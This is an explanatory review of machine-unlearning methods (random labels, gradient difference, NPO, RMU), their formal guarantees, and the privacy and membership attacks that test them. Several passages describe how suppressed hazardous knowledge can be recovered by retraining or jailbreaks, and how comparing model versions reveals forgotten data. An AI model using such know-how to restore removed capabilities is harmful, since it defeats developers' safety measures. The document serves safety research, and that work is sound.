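Random labels removed the old functions almost completely, but they also destroyed the model's ability to program. The model scored 0.61 per cent on HumanEval, or one problem out of 164. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four of the model's five completions were empty and the fifth made no sense. An empty completion counts as successful forgetting because it doesn't contain the old function.

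The same thing happened in the other two models. With random labels, the HumanEval score fell from 31.7 to 3.7 per cent in StarCoder2 3B and from 57.3 to 14.6 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Gradient difference changed these scores by less than one point and still cut held-out use of the old functions to below 4 per cent. Gradient difference took about eight hours of training on average, compared with four for random labels or gradient ascent.

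Liu and colleagues recommend gradient difference for stopping a model from using deprecated functions, and their results support that, with some exceptions. In the Qwen model, it left old TensorFlow functions in 2 per cent of held-out completions but old SciPy functions in 21 per cent. In StarCoder2, functions deprecated after the model's training data ended remained in 16 per cent of completions, compared with 3.5 per cent for those deprecated earlier. Only three functions were deprecated after that date, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

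### Why forgetting spread everywhere here

Forgetting from random labels often failed to generalize to new questions on the same multiple-choice task, but when the task was code, it spread to nearly all of the model's abilities. Nobody appears to have tested why, but the choice of random answers is a likely reason.

Liu and colleagues describe their replacements as "unrelated labels". If these had nothing to do with the surrounding code, training could lower the loss on every example by making sensible code less likely after any unfinished program. That change would also ruin the model's answers to HumanEval problems, which are unfinished programs too. No single change would work this way for science questions. Making "helium" more likely may help on one question, but it does nothing for a question about the planets.

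Measurements of the models' internal states fit this account, though they don't prove it. Random labels changed the hidden states more than any other method did. In two of the three models, the changes were mostly in the final layers, where a general shift in the output could occur. In StarCoder2, the changes began in the middle layers.

Training on unrelated text also has no stopping point like an even split between two sensible answers, so it keeps lowering the probability of sensible code until the model rarely produces it.

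The held-out test was also easier than the one for science questions, because it used new code but the same old functions as the forget set. This was more like rewording a question than asking a new one. For every method, the Qwen model's use of old functions on held-out code was within half a percentage point of its use on the forget set, so the spread of forgetting to these examples was evidently not specific to random labels.

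A better random-label method for code would use sensible replacements. On each pass, the trainer could replace each piece of code with a random choice from the model's own completions that avoid the old function. The model would then learn to use the alternatives more evenly, much as it does with answer options, and the training would not push it to stop writing code.

### Was the comparison fair?

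Liu and colleagues trained every method for five epochs with the same adapter set-up, and took the settings specific to each method from earlier studies. This makes the training easy to compare, but it probably puts random labels at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues warn that training on random tokens until convergence often harms a model's general performance, and they recommend it only for brief adjustments, so five epochs may have been far too many. After training with random labels, the old functions appeared in 0.07 per cent of completions, compared with 5.06 per cent after gradient difference. The two methods' HumanEval scores were therefore measured after very different amounts of forgetting. A shorter run with random labels that stopped at 5 per cent might have done much less harm.

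Gradient difference also trained on a retain set, while random labels and plain ascent did not. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) give some idea of how much this matters by comparing random labels with gradient difference on image classifiers when both methods also trained on the images to keep. They combined accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images into one score, where 100 matches a network retrained without the forgotten images. With ordinary training, gradient difference averaged 83.8 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and random labels averaged 82.6. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where gradient difference averaged 81.8 and random labels averaged 75.1.

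In both collections, random labels did slightly better than gradient ascent on images that the network had memorised to a medium degree, and worse on those it had memorised strongly or hardly at all. Tang and Khanna also point out that random labels train a network to guess, while ascent trains it to misclassify. The gap between the methods was much smaller in these experiments than on code. But an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so even a random label is a possible answer.

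A missing retain set can't explain all the damage, though. Plain ascent had none either and trained for the same five epochs, but the Qwen model still solved 70 of the 164 HumanEval problems afterwards. Yao and colleagues also found that random tokens harmed programming more than ascent did, even with separately tuned learning rates. The two studies are good evidence against training on unrelated text to remove something from a code model. They are much weaker evidence about random answers to multiple-choice questions, which neither study tested.

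Gradient difference nearly wiped out Yi-6B's programming ability but left Qwen2.5-Coder's almost untouched. The different retain sets may explain this. Yao and colleagues used other people's code, while Liu and colleagues used text the model had written itself. Earlier experiments with small models also found that using such text limits unwanted forgetting. But the models, learning rates and forget sets differed as well, so this is only a guess.

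A fairer test would use the same retain set for every method, try several learning rates and run lengths for each, and compare runs that reach the same held-out score on the target. For example, an experimenter could train with each method until the old functions appear in 5 per cent of validation completions, then compare HumanEval scores and total training time, including the search for settings.

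### Which method suits which aim

The evidence supports different first choices for different aims:

| Aim | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model guess between fixed options | Random labels, redrawn each epoch | Forgetting may not spread to new questions |
| Stop one kind of output but keep the alternatives | Gradient difference, with the model's own alternatives as the retain set | The loss has no minimum, so the run needs a fixed limit |
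| Reduce an output with as few side effects as possible | NPO | More of the old output remains |
| Imitate a model that never saw certain texts | Ascent with a KL term, tuned to that model's estimated accuracy | Training can easily go too far |
| Suppress hazardous knowledge in free text | RMU | Retraining can bring the knowledge back |

The choice between the first two rows depends on whether an occasional correct answer is acceptable. If it isn't, and the task has only two possible answers, gradient difference can have the same drawback as flipped labels, because a reliably wrong answer reveals the right one.

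NPO's side effects also depend on the material. It had some of the mildest side effects on code, but it wiped out the knowledge Llama 2 was supposed to keep in the news-article test. The safest course is to run a small trial on the actual task before choosing a method.

If a method uses a retain set, its format should match the forget set's. Yao, Xu and Liu found that when the two formats differ substantially, a model can learn to base its output on the prompt's format alone. If the forget set has two-option science questions and the retain set has only essays, the model may learn to guess whenever it sees two options. Adding two-option questions on other subjects to the retain set would penalize that shortcut.

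## What the procedure can and cannot guarantee

Unlike a test, which covers only the models and questions in it, a guarantee would cover every model that a procedure produces, as long as certain conditions hold. Researchers have defined several guarantees for unlearning, but none has been proved for random-label fine-tuning. If the purpose is to delete training data, random answers are also the wrong result to aim for.

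### What a guarantee would say

The strictest standard is exact unlearning. The same data can produce many different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are partly random. Let θ be the weights after training on all the data, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and θ_R the weights of a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

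Pr[U(θ) ∈ S] = Pr[θ_R ∈ S]

Unlearning produces each kind of model exactly as often as retraining would, so nobody could tell from the weights which of the two the developer had done.

The approximate form, borrowed from research on privacy, allows a small difference:

Pr[U(θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[θ_R ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. Yoon and colleagues also accept other measures of distance, including ones that compare outputs instead of weights, as long as the baseline is a retrained model.

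Deeb and Roger define a standard that needs no retrained model. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had reflected that, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

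A test can disprove the claim that a model's weights hold no information about a fact, but can't prove it. If someone can use the weights to guess a fifty-fifty fact correctly 75 per cent of the time, the weights hold at least about 0.19 bits of information about it, out of a maximum of one bit. If one attack does no better than chance, a better one might still succeed. The standard of holding no information also applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, so it doesn't cover skills.

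Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, come closer to a standard for unlearning skills. They compare the unlearned model with one that never trained on any example of the unwanted behaviour, including examples outside the forget set. Matching that second model is much harder than deleting known examples. They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which methods that could remove the effects of corrupted data failed badly when the developer had found only some of it.

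But their definition requires a clear set of training examples to leave out. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from many kinds of examples. School science is also hard to leave out, since it turns up in textbooks, news reports and recipes. Chance accuracy is a convenient but rough substitute for the accuracy of a model that had never seen any science, because such a model could still rule out some silly answers.

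### Why random labels come with no proof

Proofs about unlearning usually need assumptions that language models don't satisfy. Yao and colleagues point out that the transformer, the network design behind these models, is neither convex nor Lipschitz. Convexity would ensure that any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, and the Lipschitz property would limit how quickly a function can change. Without these properties, it is hard to bound the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one.

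Random labels have an additional problem, because their loss depends only on the answers to the forget set. The earlier calculation about breadth shows that, in a linear model, training on 1,000 questions leaves at least 3,096 of 4,096 directions in the weights unchanged, whatever the labels are. If the weights in those directions depend on Y, then I(U(θ), Y) stays above zero however long the training lasts.

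A real network also changes its features during training, so the calculation doesn't carry over exactly. But the calculation shows that a model can answer the forget set purely at random and still hold information about the correct answers. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes from the experimental literature that fine-tuning methods typically mask capabilities and leave the underlying patterns in the network largely intact.

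Surveys disagree on how to classify unlearning methods. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by intended purpose, putting training on incorrect labels under suppression and gradient ascent under removal. Yoon and colleagues put both under suppression. *SoK* also discusses evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it, so a method's intended purpose doesn't show what it does.

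### Does retraining give a fixed target?

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that methods using only gradients from the forget set therefore cannot reproduce the model that retraining without that set would give.

Their proof covers gradient ascent on linear models. It takes two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so that their weights differ by some amount Δ. After t steps of ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

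(I + M)ᵗ Δ

Here I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the learning rate and the forget-set inputs. The difference grows exponentially along the directions that the forget set covers. Eventually the two models' predictions differ so much that they can't both be close to the predictions of the same retrained model.

If both models in this example instead trained toward the same random answers with a small enough learning rate, the plus sign would become a minus. The difference between the models would then shrink along the directions that the forget set covers and stay the same in all others. The models would come to agree on the forget set but could still differ elsewhere, so random labels avoid the runaway divergence without guaranteeing a match to retraining.

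Yu and colleagues also tested five Llama and Qwen models with one to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on general instructions, information about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests, placing the refusals first, second, third or last. They then made the models unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by only 2.9 when they came last. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

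Yu and colleagues found that unlearning was slowest for the most recently learned material in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. They didn't test random labels, but the finding could matter there because Zhang and colleagues trained on the correct answers immediately before the random ones. However, random labels may not cause the same delay, because they change the model most when it is confident, while gradient ascent changes it most when it isn't.

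The impossibility result depends on both models having the same target. Yoon and colleagues define the target as the model that the same training procedure would produce without the forget set. If that procedure includes the order of the stages, each model has its own target, and a divergence between the two models doesn't prove that either has missed its target. The experiments still show that a recipe tuned on one model may work quite differently on another with a different training history. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use a retain set, though they doubt that such methods scale well.

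Yoon and colleagues reply more generally to the objection that retraining is impractical. They argue that a goal can be worth defining even if nobody can reach it, and that replacing it with an easier one only hides which guarantee a developer is claiming. A developer who can't retrain should name a substitute, such as a smaller model trained with and without the data or the last checkpoint from before the data was added, and explain what it does and doesn't approximate.

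### Why chance is the wrong target for deleting data

A model that never saw a text may still predict it well. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score. The score is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability after training on everything except that example. Suppose these are 95 and 85 per cent for a science question. The model learned most of what it needs from other sources, so removing the influence of that question should lower the probability by only 10 points. Random labels would lower it by 45 points, to 50 per cent. If the score is close to zero, deleting the example requires no change to the model.

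Under the (ε, δ) standard, this error can be very large. Suppose the forget set has 100 such questions, retrained models get each one right with 85 per cent probability, and models trained on random labels guess independently. Let S be the set of models that get at least 70 right. Almost every retrained model is in S, but a guessing model has only about one chance in 25,000 of being in it. With δ at zero, e^ε would have to be at least about 25,000, compared with 1.105 in the earlier example. A procedure that succeeds in making the model guess therefore falls far short of imitating retraining.

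The conflict between forgetting and retaining is clearest when text is duplicated. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a developer has to remove one of two identical copies of a passage, but random-token training also ruins the model's predictions for the copy the developer was allowed to keep. No retain set can fully resolve this, because the model can't predict the same text both well and randomly.

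The experiment with 500 scientific papers is a realistic case in which the model needed almost no change. The original model predicted 69.02 per cent of the papers' tokens correctly, and the estimate for a retrained model was 68.98 per cent. Fine-tuning on random tokens lowered accuracy to 68.92 per cent, slightly below that estimate. The model also solved 23 of the 164 HumanEval programming problems afterwards, down from 27. This drop is small, but so was any possible benefit from the training.

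Fine-tuning a model on random answers can also reveal what the developer removed. If a model predicts most widely reprinted articles well but produces random text for one, an outsider may suspect that someone asked for that article to be deleted. Golatkar and colleagues' image classifiers were similarly revealing, because their predictions on the forgotten images were unusually uncertain.

### Evidence from privacy attacks

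Graves and colleagues reported the most encouraging privacy results for relabelling, in image classifiers, where one pass stopped their membership attack. But continuing to train without the target images, a method they consider inadequate, also cut the share of those images that the attack identified, from 97 per cent to 9 per cent after one pass and to zero after three. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that relabelling removed the information.

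They also report only the share of target images that the attack caught. An attack normally flags some images that were never in the training data, so a share of zero could itself be unusual. A better test would compare the share of relabelled images caught with the share of the same images caught in a retrained model.

In their other attack, Graves and colleagues tried to reconstruct a typical image of a handwritten 3 from the network. After relabelling, the attack no longer produced anything useful, though they had to judge this by eye. In both attacks, the attacker could see only the current model, not the version from before unlearning.

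Access to the model from both before and after unlearning makes attacks easier. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a model's predictions before and after unlearning to identify records that had been in the training data. Hu and colleagues (2024) used the two versions to infer the features and labels of the forgotten data. Anyone who saved a copy of an openly released model before its update could try such a comparison.

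Zheng and colleagues tried to identify which class of images a model had forgotten, using only the unlearned model. For each class, they generated an input that the model would classify as that class, then looked for classes where its confidence stayed low. With full access to a network trained on random incorrect labels to forget one of ten classes, they correctly identified every class as forgotten or kept.

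Without access to the weights, the attack sorted only 74 to 77 per cent of the classes correctly. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but by their definition of success, an attacker who simply declared that the model had forgotten nothing would score 90 per cent. The attack is therefore convincing only with full access to the model.

The deletion was about as easy to detect in networks retrained without the class, with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent under full access. Exact unlearning guarantees only that a model reveals no more than a retrained one would, so the model can still reveal that a whole class is missing.

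For language models, Yao and colleagues measured how well an attack could tell forget-set texts from similar texts that the model had not trained on. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen new one, so 50 per cent means guessing:

| Material | Original model | After random tokens | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scientific papers | 50.8% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
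| 100 books | 74.0% | 63.7% | 58.5% |
| 2,000 code files | 81.9% | 80.6% | 74.3% |

Fine-tuning on random tokens barely hid the code files from the attack, even though it damaged the model's programming ability more than gradient ascent did. It hid the books better, but the attack still worked on them. The papers were already almost undetectable before any unlearning.

### What a safety claim should require

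Developers concerned with safety may not need any of these standards. A company may only want a model to stop giving dangerous instructions, and Yoon and colleagues agree that controlling output is often enough for that. They object to presenting it as proof that the data no longer influences the model. Deeb and Roger also say that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach. They prefer the stricter test because it is difficult to know how hard the information is to reach, and researchers have overestimated models' resistance to jailbreaks before.

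Barez and colleagues suggest that even if a model has completely lost the steps of a particular cyberattack, it might work them out again from ordinary programming knowledge. Removing that knowledge too would harm legitimate uses, and might stop the model from recognising vulnerabilities it should avoid. The example is hypothetical, but it explains why a multiple-choice score at chance isn't enough to show that a model is safe.

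Some researchers regard deleting identifiable data as the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is clearer than a broad capability. Fine-tuning on random answers, however, has a sensible aim for removing a two-option skill but the wrong one for removing a person's records.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deleting the influence of specified data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. Random-label fine-tuning of a skill is an attempt at unlearning only under the second definition. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, if each qualifier also specified what counts as evidence. A developer can avoid the dispute by stating in full what they claim the procedure did.

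### Matching claims to evidence

The right test depends on who might try to get the material out. Deeb and Roger suggest using direct prompts to measure what ordinary users will see, and testing how quickly the model relearns the material to assess the risk from attackers with little computing power. For jailbreaks and other attacks by people who don't already know the information, they recommend retraining the model on independent facts.

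| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can random labels support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model does worse on these questions | Accuracy and answer probabilities on the forget set, before and after | Yes |
| The model does worse on this kind of question | Enough held-out questions, in more than one format, and a control run on an unrelated task | On some tasks, so each task needs its own test |
| Retraining doesn't easily bring the skill back | Retraining with a search over settings, compared with a model that never had the skill | Nobody has shown this, and results for related methods count against it |
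| The weights no longer hold certain facts | Retraining on independent facts, which can disprove the claim but not prove it | No |
| The model no longer reflects certain training data | Comparison with a retrained model or a stated substitute, including privacy attacks | No, because chance is the wrong target |

For the last claim, Yoon and colleagues also want tests of abilities the model gained from the data. If the forget set contains mathematics solutions, an evaluator should test the model on new problems and compare its score with the reference model's. A higher score suggests that some influence remains, while a lower one means the training removed ability the model should have kept. A developer who reports only that accuracy fell can't distinguish these outcomes.

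Test results can support a claim about one kind of question without a proof. For example, a developer could reasonably write that after random-label training, a particular model scored 51 per cent on 1,000 new two-option science questions, with a margin of error of three points, and kept its scores on the listed unrelated tasks. That claim would not cover other models, free-text questions or users who can fine-tune the weights.

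### Leaving the material out of pre-training

Filtering the data before pre-training gives a stronger guarantee. The model never learns from the excluded documents, so filtering automatically meets the exact standard for them, and it meets the mutual-information standard for any fact that the remaining data neither states nor implies. Both results depend on the filter catching every copy. Even then, the model may still learn the unwanted behaviour from the remaining data, as did the image generator that drew Mickey Mouse after training on holiday snapshots.

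For skills, the protection from filtering also depends on the model's general capability. If a developer filters everything about one programming language out of the training data, a capable model that knows several others might still learn it quickly from new material. But someone would have to supply that material, whereas a reminder may be enough to restore a skill that is only hidden.

The main drawback of filtering the data is that it has to be done before pre-training. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pre-training for a model that already exists. A developer can still filter the data for the next model, but that model will also lack any useful knowledge that the filter removes.

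Repeating only the fine-tuning takes far less compute than retraining the whole model. Yao and colleagues put typical fine-tuning sets at about a million tokens or fewer, compared with about a trillion for pre-training. If the unwanted data entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can return to the checkpoint from before that stage and fine-tune again without the data. This achieves exact unlearning without random labels.
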